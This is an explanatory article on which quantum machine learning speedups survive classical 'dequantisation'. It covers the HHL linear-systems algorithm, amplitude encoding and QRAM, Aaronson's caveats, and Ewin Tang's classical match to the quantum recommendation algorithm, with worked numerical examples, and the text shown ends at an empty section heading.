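# Which quantum machine learning speedups survive, and what they mean for AI forecasts

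## What is a quantum speedup for machine learning?

Quantum machine learning is the study of algorithms that run on quantum computers and find patterns in data, for example to group similar items, fit curves, recommend products or train models. The field grew quickly after 2009, when Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for linear equations whose running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of unknowns. Much of machine learning involves solving linear equations, and researchers soon built on this algorithm to develop others for clustering, classification and recommendation, many with a claimed exponential advantage over ordinary ("classical") computers. From 2018 on, researchers reduced several of those claimed advantages through dequantisation, which means finding a classical algorithm that, given comparable access to the data, is at most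 polynomially slower than the quantum one.

The surviving speedups matter for AI forecasts because training and running AI models is largely linear algebra on big arrays of numbers. In *Mind the gaps*, Eisert and Preskill (2025) consider the potential for useful quantum advantage in complete machine learning tasks "largely unknown", because there are proofs for hand-picked examples and little else. Much of the difficulty comes from how a quantum computer stores a list of numbers.

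### Numbers as amplitudes

A classical bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit's state consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Amplitudes can be negative, and in general are complex numbers, and their squared magnitudes add up to 1. Two qubits have four amplitudes, for the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. A quantum gate acts on one or two qubits but can change all the amplitudes at once, by a linear rule that is "unitary", meaning it keeps the sum of the squared magnitudes at 1. Because amplitudes have signs, contributions to the same string can cancel, and quantum algorithms get their power from making the contributions to unwanted strings cancel.

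A measurement returns a single string of n bits, with probability equal to the squared magnitude of its amplitude, and erases the rest of the state, so nobody can read the amplitudes directly.

Amplitude encoding stores a vector of N numbers in the amplitudes of about log N qubits. For example, the squared entries of the vector (3, 1, −1, 5) add up to 36, so its length, or norm, is 6. Dividing every entry by 6 gives four valid amplitudes for two qubits.

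| Index | Entry | Amplitude | Chance that a measurement returns this index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 3 | 1/2 | 25% |
| 01 | 1 | 1/6 | 2.8% |
| 10 | −1 | −1/6 | 2.8% |
| 11 | 5 | 5/6 | 69.4% |

By the same method, a million numbers fit into 20 qubits and a billion into 30. But measuring the two qubits above returns only an index, most often 11, and not the number 5. The minus sign doesn't affect the probabilities, and the norm of 6 has to be stored separately in ordinary memory. Anyone who wants the entries must prepare and measure the state many times and count how often each index appears. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) cites a general theorem, Holevo's bound, by which n qubits yield only about n classical bits of retrievable information, however many amplitudes they have.

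Loading data into a quantum computer also takes computation. *From Bits to Qubits* (Zhang, Rattew and colleagues, 2026), a review of data encoding, reports that the number of gates needed to prepare a general n-qubit state grows in proportion to 2ⁿ, so loading a million unrelated numbers takes about a million gates. Spare qubits let many of these gates run at the same time, but the gates are still needed.

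In theory, quantum random access memory (QRAM) gets around this. Ordinary memory takes an address and returns the entry stored there. QRAM takes a superposition of addresses and returns a superposition of address-and-entry pairs, so one lookup can access the whole database. However, *An Introduction to Quantum Machine Learning for Engineers* (2022) notes that measuring straight after the lookup gives the same result as looking up a random address in ordinary memory.

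QRAM makes amplitude encoding fast if it stores partial sums of the squared entries. In the example, the squares in the first half of the vector add up to 10 and those in the second half to 26. One rotation gives the left qubit the amplitudes √(10/36) and √(26/36). A second rotation, on the right qubit, splits the 10 into 9 and 1 and the 26 into 1 and 25, and puts in the minus sign. Its angle depends on the left qubit. Each doubling of the vector's length adds one round of rotation, so a billion entries take 30 rounds. Filling the memory still takes a pass through all the data.

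### The linear-systems algorithm

*Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) introduced a method, now usually called HHL, for solving Ax = b, where A is an N-by-N matrix, b is a known vector and x is the unknown. Fitting a line to data points by least squares is a problem of this form. HHL takes three inputs: a procedure for preparing b as a quantum state, a procedure that lists the nonzero entries of any row of A, and a bound on a number κ, explained below. The output is a register of about log N qubits whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of x. The computer never writes down A, b or x in full.

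HHL solves the equations using the eigenvectors of A, which are the directions that A only stretches or shrinks. The factor for each direction is its eigenvalue. (HHL handles symmetric matrices and their complex counterparts directly, and turns any other matrix into one of these at twice the size.) HHL splits b into pieces along the eigenvectors and divides each piece by its eigenvalue. Suppose b has a piece of 0.6 along a direction with eigenvalue 1 and a piece of 0.8 along a direction with eigenvalue 1/4. Then x has the pieces 0.6 and 3.2. Dividing by a small eigenvalue also magnifies errors, so an error of 0.01 in the piece of 0.8 becomes an error of 0.04 in x. The condition number κ measures this effect as the ratio of the largest to the smallest relevant eigenvalue, which is 4 in this example.

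HHL performs the division on amplitudes. It evolves the state of b under A for many durations in superposition, so that each eigenvector picks up a phase at a rate set by its eigenvalue. A Fourier transform converts these phases into labels that record the eigenvalue λ of each component of b. The computer then rotates one extra qubit so that its amplitude for 1 is proportional to 1/λ, erases the labels by running the earlier steps backwards, and measures the extra qubit. If the result is 1, the other qubits hold the solution. Otherwise, the attempt has failed.

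The running time depends partly on the sparsity s, which is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row, and the error ε allowed in the output state. Labelling the smallest eigenvalues accurately enough takes an evolution of length κ/ε, and simulating each unit of time takes about log(N)·s² operations. The final measurement may succeed with a probability as low as about 1/κ², but a technique called amplitude amplification reduces the expected number of attempts from κ² to about κ. Multiplying these factors gives a running time of about log(N)·s²·κ²/ε.

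Harrow and colleagues compared HHL with the conjugate gradient method, a standard classical solver that takes about N·s·κ·log(1/ε) steps, or N·s·√κ·log(1/ε) if all the eigenvalues are positive. With ten nonzero entries per row, κ = 100 and an error of 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, the two methods take a similar number of steps for a million unknowns, 2 billion for HHL and 4.6 billion for the general classical formula. For a trillion unknowns, HHL's count only doubles to 4 billion, while the classical count rises to 4.6 quadrillion.

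Later work has reduced the dependence on everything except N, which left no room for improvement. *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence* (Childs, Kothari and Somma, 2015) replaced the factor 1/ε with a power of log(1/ε). In September 2026, *An Optimal Quantum Linear Systems Algorithm* (Bravo-Prieto, Harrow and Kothari, 2026) showed that a quantum algorithm can solve the problem by looking at the matrix about κ·√s·log(1/ε) times, and proved that no quantum algorithm can do better in general. For the numbers above, that is roughly 1,500 lookups, again ignoring constants.

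Many matrices in data analysis are not square. A table of a million customers by ten thousand products, for example, has no eigenvalues, so singular values are used instead. Any matrix turns the sphere of all vectors of length 1 into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of its half-axes. The condition number κ is then the ratio of the largest to the smallest relevant singular value. A matrix has low rank if only a few of its singular values differ from zero. In practice, the term also covers matrices where a few singular values carry nearly all the weight, as they would if a couple of dozen tastes accounted for most of what the customers buy. The quantum singular value transformation (QSVT) applies a polynomial to all the singular values of a matrix at once and covers most quantum linear algebra. It starts from a "block encoding", a unitary operation that contains the matrix,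 suitably scaled, as one block. A polynomial close to 1/x inverts the matrix, and one close to a step function keeps the large singular values and removes the small ones. A higher-degree polynomial requires the circuit to use the block encoding more often, and a large κ requires a high degree.

### Aaronson's conditions

HHL prepares a state that encodes the solution, under assumptions about how the data are supplied. Complexity theorist Scott Aaronson set out four such assumptions in *Read the fine print* (*Nature Physics*, April 2015). If any one of them fails, the exponential speedup is lost.

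The computer has to load b quickly. If the number of steps needed to prepare the state grows as a power of N, loading alone removes the speedup. A QRAM that holds only the entries of b is enough only if they are roughly equal in size. Aaronson explains why in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*. If one entry is 1 and all the others are 0, measuring the state reveals where the 1 is. Preparing that state can't be exponentially fast, because a theorem from the 1990s rules out exponentially fast quantum search of an unstructured list. For uneven entries, the memory must also hold partial sums or pointers to the large entries, or else b must follow a formula simple enough for the computer to prepare the state without QRAM. Whether a large QRAM will ever be practical is an open question, according to the survey *Quantum algorithms* (2023).

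The matrix A must either be sparse, with a quick way to find the nonzero entries of each row, or have some other structure that lets the computer simulate evolution under A efficiently. It must also be well-conditioned, because if its condition number κ grows as a power of N, so does the running time.

The user can read out only limited information about x. Measuring the output can reveal the position of an unusually large entry of x, or the approximate inner product of x with a fixed vector, but learning one particular entry generally takes about N repetitions. The output can still answer some useful questions. For example, *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) explains that if every entry of x is either 1 or −1, the state allows an estimate of the share that are −1.

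More than a decade later, the list has changed little. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) restates it for QSVT: the time to block-encode A and to prepare b must grow no faster than a power of log N. It adds that estimating a quantity to precision ε by repeated measurement takes about 1/ε² runs. The improved solvers' gain in precision therefore applies to the quantum state but not to the numbers read from it. Conditioning is now less of a limit for some systems, because recent solvers depend on an effective condition number that can be much smaller than κ.

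Aaronson knew of one attempt to meet all four conditions. Clader, Jacobs and Sprouse used HHL to calculate how objects scatter electromagnetic waves. The matrix was sparse, and κ stayed bounded in numerical tests after they preconditioned the system (rewrote it in a better-behaved form). Regular shapes allowed the computer to calculate the matrix entries itself, and they needed only a single property of x. But they could not rule out a classical algorithm that does about as well on the same restricted problem. Each condition that makes the quantum algorithm fast also narrows the task, which may make it easier for a classical computer too.

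### What a speedup can save

"Speedup" usually refers to time, meaning the total number of elementary steps. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (LaRose, 2024) compares the best quantum algorithm on the best quantum computer with the best classical algorithm on the best classical computer. It calls the result a moving target because all four keep improving.

Many theorems concern query complexity, the number of times an algorithm must look at its input, rather than running time. Finding one marked item in an unsorted list of N takes on the order of N queries classically and √N on a quantum computer. Queries are easier to reason about than time because one can often prove that an algorithm needs at least a certain number of them to determine the answer. Using fewer queries saves time only if each query is fast, and for large data sets that again raises the problem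 of QRAM.

A quantum computer may also save memory, because n qubits can hold 2ⁿ amplitudes. Holevo's bound limits how much classical information can be read out of those qubits, but some problems need only a short answer. Huang and colleagues describe a task in which one person holds a vector with 2ⁿ entries and another must decide whether it lies in a given subspace or at right angles to it. Sending enough information to decide takes on the order of 2ⁿ classical bits but only about n qubits. Unlike nearly every claim about saving time, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

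Finally, a quantum computer can reduce the number of samples, meaning the examples or experiments that a learner has to collect. For certain tasks in physics, a learner that can store quantum states and process them together needs exponentially fewer experiments than one that records each measurement result classically. A quantum computer can need fewer samples or less memory without being any faster, so a claim of "exponential advantage" means little unless the reader knows which resource is saved.

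The size of a speedup matters as much as its kind. A speedup is polynomial when the number of steps a classical computer needs grows only as a fixed power of the number a quantum computer needs, and exponential when it grows exponentially in that number. If a quantum computer needs 50 steps, the classical computer needs 2,500 with a quadratic speedup, 6.25 million with a quartic one, and about 10¹⁵ with an exponential one. Kammerlander and colleagues leave quadratic speedups out of their compendium because the overheads of early error-corrected machines will probably cancel them out. They also warn that a speedup in this sense describes how the number of steps grows, and doesn't guarantee that the quantum computer is faster at any problem size people care about.

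### How secure is the speedup of HHL?

The complexity class BPP contains the yes-or-no problems that classical randomised computers can solve with a small chance of error in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. BQP is the equivalent class for quantum computers, and it includes everything in BPP. Most researchers believe that BQP is larger, though nobody has proved it. The best-known evidence is factoring, for which Peter Shor found a fast quantum algorithm in the 1990s, while decades of work have produced no fast classical one.

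Harrow and colleagues connected HHL to this question by showing that linear equations can encode any quantum computation. Their construction adds a clock to a quantum circuit with T gates. An operation U applies the next gate and moves the clock forward one tick. After the last gate, U leaves the circuit's state unchanged for a stretch of idle ticks, then undoes the circuit so that the process loops. The matrix for the linear equations is A = I − e^(−1/T)·U, where I is the identity matrix. Just as 1/(1 − r) equals 1 + r + r² + …, the inverse of A is a sum over all powers of U with slowly shrinking weights, so the solution x is a superposition of the circuit's states at every tick. Measuring the clock gives an idle tick with a probability of at least one in ten, in which case the remaining qubits hold the circuit's output. A is sparse, and its condition number is only about T.

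A classical algorithm for the same task, with a running time polynomial in log N, κ and 1/ε, could therefore simulate every efficient quantum computation, and BPP would equal BQP. So the general speedup of HHL is as safe as the belief that quantum computers are more powerful than classical ones. But Aaronson objects that the systems of equations in this proof are extremely artificial, and that the speedup really comes from whatever quantum algorithm is encoded in them. The proof doesn't show that the speedup holds for the equations that arise from a table of customers and products.

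### When is a comparison fair?

Aaronson's essay gives a small example that anticipates much of what came later. In 2013 Lloyd, Mohseni and Rebentrost proposed a quantum algorithm that assigns a new data point to one of two clusters by estimating which cluster's average is closer. For m points with n entries each, it takes about log(mn)/ε steps, which they described as an exponential speedup. But the algorithm needs the data points as quantum states. Preparing these states from a QRAM by the straightforward method requires entries of roughly equal size, and for such data classical random sampling gives the same estimate in about log(mn)/ε² steps. The exponential speedup came largely from comparing a quantum algorithm that was given prepared states with a classical algorithm that had to read every number.

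In *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling* (2019), the computer scientist Ewin Tang turned this observation into a general standard. When a quantum algorithm receives its input as ready-made states, the classical algorithm it is compared with should get sampling-and-query access. This means it can look up any entry of the vector, look up the norm, and draw random indices with probability proportional to the squared entries. For the vector (3, 1, −1, 5), a draw returns the index 11 with probability 25/36, the same as measuring the two qubits. Tang argues that this kind of access is almost always easier to arrange in practice than the quantum states.

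A comparison is fair only if both machines have comparable access to the data and produce the same output. The conjugate gradient method returns all N entries of x, while HHL produces a quantum state that yields one index per measurement or, after many runs, an estimate of one property. Comparing HHL's log N scaling with the classical method's N scaling therefore compares two different tasks. The classical algorithm should also be allowed to return only a randomly sampled index or a single estimate, with the same error.

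Under this rule, Tang found a classical algorithm in 2018 that matches a well-known quantum algorithm for recommendations to within a polynomial factor. But quantum computers keep a large advantage on some tasks, such as comparing one vector with the Fourier transform of another. If a quantum computer can prepare both vectors as quantum states quickly, it needs only a logarithmic number of steps. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proved that for random vectors with n entries, any classical algorithm needs at least about √n/log n steps.

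## How did a classical algorithm match the quantum recommendation system?

An online shop keeps a table with a row for each user and a column for each product. Most entries are blank because most users have never tried most of the products, and the shop wants to pick a product that a particular user will like. Kerenidis and Prakash (2016), in *Quantum Recommendation Systems*, gave a quantum algorithm for this task whose running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the table's size. The classical algorithms known at the time were far slower. Tang (2018), in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems*, gave a classical algorithm that is at most polynomially slower than the quantum one. It works because the data structure that lets a quantum computer load the table quickly also lets a classical computer sample from it quickly.

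### From a patchy table to one product

The complete table, T, has m rows, one per user, and n columns, one per product. An entry is 1 if the product is a good recommendation for the user and 0 if it isn't. The shop knows only part of T. Both papers assume that it has seen each entry with fixed probability p, independently of the others. The shop divides the entries it has seen by p, to make up for the missing ones, and writes 0 everywhere else. The resulting table, A, equals T on average.

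Filling the gaps is possible only if T has some structure. Both papers assume that T is close to a table of low rank k, on the grounds that people choose products for a few common reasons, such as price, quality and popularity. In the survey *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* (2018), the physicist John Preskill suggests 100 million users, a million products and a rank of about 100 as practical figures.

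Each singular value of a table has a corresponding singular vector, which here is a pattern of preferences across the products. Patterns with larger singular values account for more of the table. Classical systems of the time computed the k main patterns in advance and stored each as a list of n numbers. When a user arrived, the system compared that user's row with every stored pattern. This takes about n·k steps, or 100 million at Preskill's sizes.

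Kerenidis and Prakash pointed out that a shop needs only a single entry that is probably a 1, not the whole table or even a whole row. If a table T̃ approximates T with a relative error of ε in the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), the shop can draw an entry of T̃ with probability proportional to its square. The draw is a bad recommendation if T has a 0 in that place, in which case the entry's whole value in T̃ is error. Because the total error is small, bad draws are rare, with a probability of at most (ε/(1 − ε))², or about 1.2% for ε = 0.1.

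That figure is an average in which users who like many products count for more. To extend it to typical users, Kerenidis and Prakash assume that most people like roughly the same number of products. If 90% of users like a number of products within a factor of 1.1 of the average, the error over these typical users rises by a factor of at most 1.5.

The table A is a poor approximation of T because so much of it is blank. But the gaps fall at random, and random errors spread thinly over all directions, while shared tastes are concentrated in a few. Keeping only the large singular values of A therefore removes most of the noise. To recommend a product to a user, an algorithm can project the user's row onto the singular vectors with large singular values, then draw a product with probability proportional to the square of its entry in the result.

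For example, suppose a service has four films. Half of its many users like films 1 and 2, which are thrillers, and the other half like films 3 and 4, which are comedies. The two patterns are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). A new user has liked film 1 and watched nothing else, so their row is (1, 0, 0, 0). This is the sum of (½, ½, 0, 0), which follows the thriller pattern, and (½, −½, 0, 0), which matches no pattern in the table. Dropping the second part leaves (½, ½, 0, 0), so a draw returns film 1 or film 2 with equal probability. If it returns film 1, which the user has already watched, the service can draw again.

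### The quantum algorithm

Kerenidis and Prakash's algorithm performs this projection on a quantum state:

1. The computer loads the user's row as a state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries. Any such state is a superposition of the table's singular vectors, even though nobody has calculated them.
2. It estimates the singular value of every vector in the superposition. The way the table is stored makes two reflections easy to perform, and doing one after the other turns each singular vector by an angle θ, where cos(θ/2) is the singular value divided by the Frobenius norm of A. A routine called phase estimation measures these angles without collapsing the superposition and records the results in a separate register. In the film example, the two patterns turn by 90° and everything that matches no pattern turns by 180°.
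3. It sets an extra qubit to 0 where the estimate is above a threshold and to 1 where it is below.
4. It runs the estimation backwards to erase the recorded values.
5. It measures the extra qubit. If the result is 0, the remaining qubits hold the projected row. If the result is 1, the computer starts again.
6. It measures the remaining qubits and obtains the number of one product.

For the new film user, the measurement in step 5 gives 0 half the time, because each of the row's two parts has half the squared length. Kerenidis and Prakash show that for most typical users the chance of success does not shrink as the table grows.

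The running time depends mainly on how precisely the computer must estimate the singular values. The squares of the singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so at most k of them can be as large as the Frobenius norm divided by √k. Kerenidis and Prakash set the threshold at about this level, times a factor that depends on the accuracy and on p. Without that factor, the threshold for k = 100 is a tenth of the Frobenius norm. The algorithm may wrongly keep singular values up to a third below the threshold, so the estimates only need to be accurate to about a sixtieth of the norm. Phase estimation therefore uses the pair of reflections roughly 60 times.

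Each use takes a few passes through trees that have about 20 levels for a million products and 27 for 100 million users. One recommendation therefore takes tens of thousands of lookups, compared with 100 million steps for the classical method. In general, the time is polynomial in the rank k and in the logarithm of the table's size.

The quantum algorithm was a leading candidate for an exponential advantage because it avoided the problems Aaronson had listed for HHL. It came with an explicit method for loading the data. The table could be dense. Its condition number didn't matter because the algorithm discards small singular values instead of dividing by them. Reading out the answer wasn't an obstacle either, because the shop needs only one measured product.

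One demanding assumption of the model is that the shop already knows a constant fraction of the full table. If that fraction were 10%, an average user would have given an opinion on 100,000 of the million products. Tang calls this impractical, and notes that other methods of completing a table provably work with a fraction that shrinks as the table grows. But the quantum and classical algorithms both rely on this assumption, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

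### A proof that failed

Kerenidis and Prakash had shown that their algorithm was exponentially faster than every known classical algorithm, but they had not ruled out a faster classical one. Preskill wrote in early 2018 that there was still no convincing theoretical argument that such an algorithm was impossible. But it was hard to see how a classical computer could find the main patterns in a table without reading most of it.

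Aaronson explains in *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization* why the missing proof looked like a formality. The quantum algorithm relied on phase estimation, which is also at the core of Shor's factoring algorithm. Without phase estimation, the only option seemed to be linear algebra on the whole table. In 2017 Aaronson offered the problem to Ewin Tang, an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin who had taken his class on quantum information. Tang was to prove that any classical algorithm must look at a number of entries that grows as a power of m and n. Tang told Quanta Magazine that the problem seemed hard but was the easiest of those offered.

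Tang spent several months trying to find a proof and came to suspect that there was none. She hesitated to trust this suspicion because Aaronson, whom she regarded as the authority, believed the opposite. As her thesis deadline approached, she wrote to him that she thought a fast classical algorithm existed. He was sceptical at first, but in June 2018 he invited her to Berkeley, where many leading researchers in the field were attending a workshop. She presented the algorithm over two mornings to an audience that included Kerenidis and Prakash. After four hours of lectures and questions, the consensus was that it looked correct. Tang, who was 18, posted the paper in July. She wrote in its first sentence that the work came from "failed efforts" to prove that the quantum speedup was exponential.

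### The tree of squared entries

The classical algorithm depends on the data structure that Kerenidis and Prakash use to load their quantum states. It is a binary tree that holds the partial sums used for amplitude encoding. For the vector (3, 1, −1, 5), the root holds 36, the next level holds 10 and 26, and the leaves hold the squares 9, 1, 1 and 25, together with the signs of the entries.

A classical computer can use the sums that set a quantum computer's rotations to make random choices instead. From the root, it goes left with probability 10/36 and right with probability 26/36. If it goes right, it then picks the 1 with probability 1/26 and the 25 with probability 25/26. It therefore reaches the last entry with probability 26/36 × 25/26 = 25/36, the same as the probability of getting that entry by measuring the quantum state. The computer can also get any entry and the norm from the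 tree, so the tree provides all three parts of sampling-and-query access.

A tree for a million products has 20 levels, so a random draw takes about 20 steps. When a user rates a new product, the computer changes one leaf and the 20 sums above it. For a whole table, the shop keeps one tree for each row and another tree whose leaves are the squared lengths of the rows. The computer uses this extra tree to draw a random user with probability proportional to the squared length of that user's row. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of filled entries, apart from a logarithmic factor.

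Finding one large entry among n small ones takes about n ordinary lookups. If the large entry holds most of the squared length, one or two random draws of this kind will usually find it.

The quantum algorithm can't simply drop the tree, because preparing a state from an arbitrary list of n numbers would then take at least about √n lookups, under the same limit on quantum search that affects loading in HHL. Tang considers it unlikely that another data structure would allow quick preparation of quantum states without also allowing quick classical sampling. The classical match to the recommendation algorithm doesn't depend on this conjecture, because Kerenidis and Prakash specified the tree.

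### Inner products from random draws

Projecting one vector onto another requires their inner product, which is found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Calculating it exactly requires reading every entry, but an algorithm with sampling-and-query access can estimate it quickly.

The vectors x = (3, 4) and y = (1, 2) have inner product 3·1 + 4·2 = 11. The squared norm of x is 9 + 16 = 25, so when the computer draws an index i from x, it gets 1 with probability 9/25 = 0.36 and 2 with probability 16/25 = 0.64. It then looks up xᵢ and yᵢ and returns 25·yᵢ/xᵢ.

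| Index drawn | Probability | Value returned | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 25 × 1/3 ≈ 8.33 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 25 × 2/4 = 12.5 | 8 |

The mean is 3 + 8 = 11, the true value. This works for vectors with any number of entries, because multiplying the probability xᵢ²/‖x‖² by the value ‖x‖²·yᵢ/xᵢ gives xᵢyᵢ, where ‖x‖ is the norm of x. Summing these products over all indices gives the inner product.

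A single draw is never exactly right in this example, so the computer averages many. The number it needs depends on the variance, which is the mean of the squared values minus the square of the mean. The mean of the squared values is at most ‖x‖²·‖y‖², because the factors of xᵢ² cancel and leave ‖x‖² times the sum of the yᵢ². In the example, it is 25 × 5 = 125, so the variance is 125 − 121 = 4. In general, the standard deviation of one draw is at most ‖x‖·‖y‖, and averaging N draws divides it by √N. An estimate with a typical error of ε·‖x‖·‖y‖ therefore takes about 1/ε² draws.

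This formula doesn't include the number of entries in the vectors, so about 10,000 draws are enough for an error of 1% of ‖x‖·‖y‖ whether the vectors have two entries or a billion. To guard against an unlucky run, Tang divides the draws into groups, averages each group and uses the median of the averages. The chance of a large error then falls exponentially with the number of groups.

Choosing indices uniformly at random would not work as well. Suppose x and y each have a million entries, with a 1 in the same place and zeros everywhere else. Uniform sampling would take about a million draws to find the 1, while sampling in proportion to the squared entries finds it on the first draw.

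The method's error scales with the lengths of the two vectors, not with their inner product, so the error can be larger than the inner product when the vectors are nearly at right angles.

### Tang's classical algorithm

The classical algorithm starts by finding the main patterns in the table, using a method that Alan Frieze, Ravi Kannan and Santosh Vempala published in 1998. The computer draws q users at random, with probability proportional to the squared length of each user's row, and rescales the chosen rows to equal length. The resulting table, S, has only q rows, but each row still has an entry for every product.

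S can stand in for A because of the same averaging that makes the inner-product estimate work. The singular vectors of A depend only on the inner products of every pair of its columns. Every row contributes to these inner products, but long rows contribute more, and the computer is more likely to draw them. The rescaling corrects for the unequal chances, so the inner products in S equal those in A on average. If error is measured relative to the squared Frobenius norm of A, the number of rows needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of users.

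S is still too wide to process, so the computer samples its columns too. It picks one of the q rows at random, draws a product from that row's tree, and repeats this until it has q columns. Rescaling again gives a q-by-q table W. An ordinary computer can find all the singular values and vectors of W by standard methods in about q³ steps. The algorithm keeps the vectors whose singular values are above a threshold, as the quantum algorithm does.

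The singular vectors of W have only q entries, while the patterns the shop needs have one for each of the n products. The computer therefore uses the singular vectors of W that assign one weight to each sampled user. Adding up the sampled users' rows with these weights and dividing by the singular value gives approximately one of the main patterns in the full table. The computer stores only the list of sampled users and the weights, and never computes this sum for all n products. When it needs one entry of a pattern, it looks up the corresponding entry in each of the q rows and combines these q numbers in the same way.

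To make a recommendation, the computer projects the user's row onto these patterns. It estimates the inner product of the user's row with each of the q sampled rows, using random draws from the user's tree. It then multiplies the q estimates by a small matrix built from the singular values and vectors of W. This step divides by the squares of singular values, which could magnify errors in the estimates, but the threshold rules out very small divisors. The result is q weights, one for each sampled row. The sum of the sampled rows, each multiplied by its weight, approximates the projected row. In the film example, the new user's row overlaps with the rows of the sampled thriller fans but not the comedy fans, so all the weight goes to thriller fans and the projected row is close to (½, ½, 0, 0).

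The last step is to draw a product from the projected row, which is known only as a weighted sum of other rows. The computer can easily draw a product from any one of those rows, but that ignores cancellation between them. For example, subtracting the row (0, 1, 1) from the row (1, 1, 0) gives (1, 0, −1), so the second product should never be drawn, although it is in both rows.

Rejection sampling solves this problem. The computer picks a row with probability proportional to the squared length of its weighted version, then draws a product from that row. It looks up that product's entry in every row and squares the weighted sum of the entries. The probability of accepting the product is this square divided by the largest value it could have had if nothing cancelled. If the product is rejected, the computer starts again.

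| Product | Chance of being drawn | Entry in the combined row | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | −1 | 1/2 |

Products 1 and 3 come out equally often and product 2 never does, as they should for the combined row. One attempt in four succeeds. Amplitudes with opposite signs cancel automatically in a quantum computer, but a classical computer has to calculate the cancellation for each product it draws, and the more cancellation there is, the more attempts fail. In the recommendation algorithm, the threshold on the singular values limits these failures because it bounds the amount of cancellation by roughly the number of patterns that could pass the threshold.

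None of these steps requires reading a full row or column. The number of lookups depends on the effective rank, the accuracy and how well the user's row fits the main patterns, but not on the number of users or products. The size of the table affects only the time each lookup takes, which grows with the logarithm of that size. The shop can also reuse the decomposition of W for many users, so it doesn't have to repeat the slowest step for every recommendation.

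Most of these ingredients were 15 to 20 years old by 2018. Kerenidis co-wrote a 2002 paper on recommendation systems that used similar sampling. In *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling*, Tang writes that earlier researchers already had the hard part, a fast way to find the low-rank approximation, but didn't notice that they could draw recommendations from it without writing out a full row. The quantum algorithm made this step look natural because a quantum computer can only return samples. Tang worried during the project that somebody must have seen it before. Aaronson told Quanta Magazine that Tang would never have found the classical algorithm without the quantum one.

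### What the result refuted

Tang used a classical algorithm to refute the claim that Kerenidis and Prakash's quantum algorithm is exponentially faster than any possible classical one. The refutation covers the complete task, from the stored table to the recommended product, when both computers can use the same tree. Tang proved that the classical recommendations are as good as the quantum ones up to constant factors, as long as the sampling error is small enough.

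The quantum algorithm was exponentially faster than the classical algorithms of 2016, and so is Tang's. The improvement came from storing the data in a tree and asking for a sample instead of a full list, neither of which requires a quantum computer. If the data arrive as an unsorted list, both algorithms lose their advantage for a single recommendation, because building the trees means reading everything once. They keep it when a shop updates its trees as ratings come in and then answers many requests.

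Tang's classical algorithm still scales worse than the quantum one in two ways. The quantum running time grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error in the output probabilities, while the classical time grows as a power of 1/ε. The classical time also rises much faster with the rank. The exponents in the 2018 proof were too large for practical use, though later work has reduced them.

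Part of this gap is permanent. In *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra*, Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026) measure difficulty by ρ, the Frobenius norm divided by the largest singular value. The square of ρ is the effective rank. For a range of problems with a fixed accuracy, a quantum computer needs about ρ lookups. They proved that any classical algorithm with sampling-and-query access needs about ρ⁴ in the worst case, apart from a logarithmic factor. One of these problems is drawing an entry from a row of a table's best rank-one approximation, which is the recommendation task with a single pattern of taste. At an effective rank of 100, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the quantum computer needs 10 lookups and the classical one needs 10,000.

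## How many other quantum learning algorithms have classical matches?

Most quantum algorithms that learn from ordinary data in a QRAM and rely on that data having low rank now have a classical match. Tang's recommendation algorithm, from July 2018, was the first of these matches. By the end of 2019 a group that included Tang had turned its sampling steps into a general method. In September 2026 a new variant of that method matched a quantum algorithm designed not to need low rank.

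### Clustering and principal components

Unlike the recommendation algorithm, most quantum learning algorithms take quantum states as input and produce one as output, so it was unclear what a matching classical algorithm should receive or return. In a second paper on dequantisation, which covers supervised clustering and quantum principal component analysis, Tang (2018) replaced each input state with sampling-and-query access to the corresponding vector, and required the classical algorithm to provide the same kind of access to its answer.

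Supervised clustering was the simpler of the two cases in that paper. Aaronson had already matched Lloyd, Mohseni and Rebentrost's quantum algorithm for data whose entries are roughly equal in size, and other researchers had matched it for sparse data. Tang removed both restrictions by writing the squared distance from the new point to the cluster's average as one inner product between two very long vectors. A classical computer can sample from one of these vectors, so it can estimate the squared distance using the inner-product method from the recommendation algorithm.

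The cost depends on Z, which is the squared length of the new point plus the average squared length of the points in the cluster. The quantum algorithm takes about Z/ε steps for an error of ε, and the classical one takes about Z²/ε². With Z = 2 and an error of 0.01, that is 200 steps against 40,000. (Tang could not verify one step of the published quantum algorithm, and made the comparison with a version that receives an extra quantum state ready-made.)

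Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a data set varies most. In a table of body measurements, for example, the first direction might be overall size. If every column of the table has an average of zero, these directions are the singular vectors with the largest singular values. A quantum algorithm from 2014, also by Lloyd, Mohseni and Rebentrost, produces these directions as quantum states. Tang's classical version finds them with the same row and column sampling as the recommendation algorithm. Both need the leading singular values to be well separated, because otherwise the individual directions are not well defined.

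The classical version is much slower here. Let K be the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the smallest singular value the user wants to find. Ignoring the dependence on error, the quantum running time grows in proportion to K and the classical running time in proportion to K¹², which is a trillion when K = 10.

### One method for many tasks

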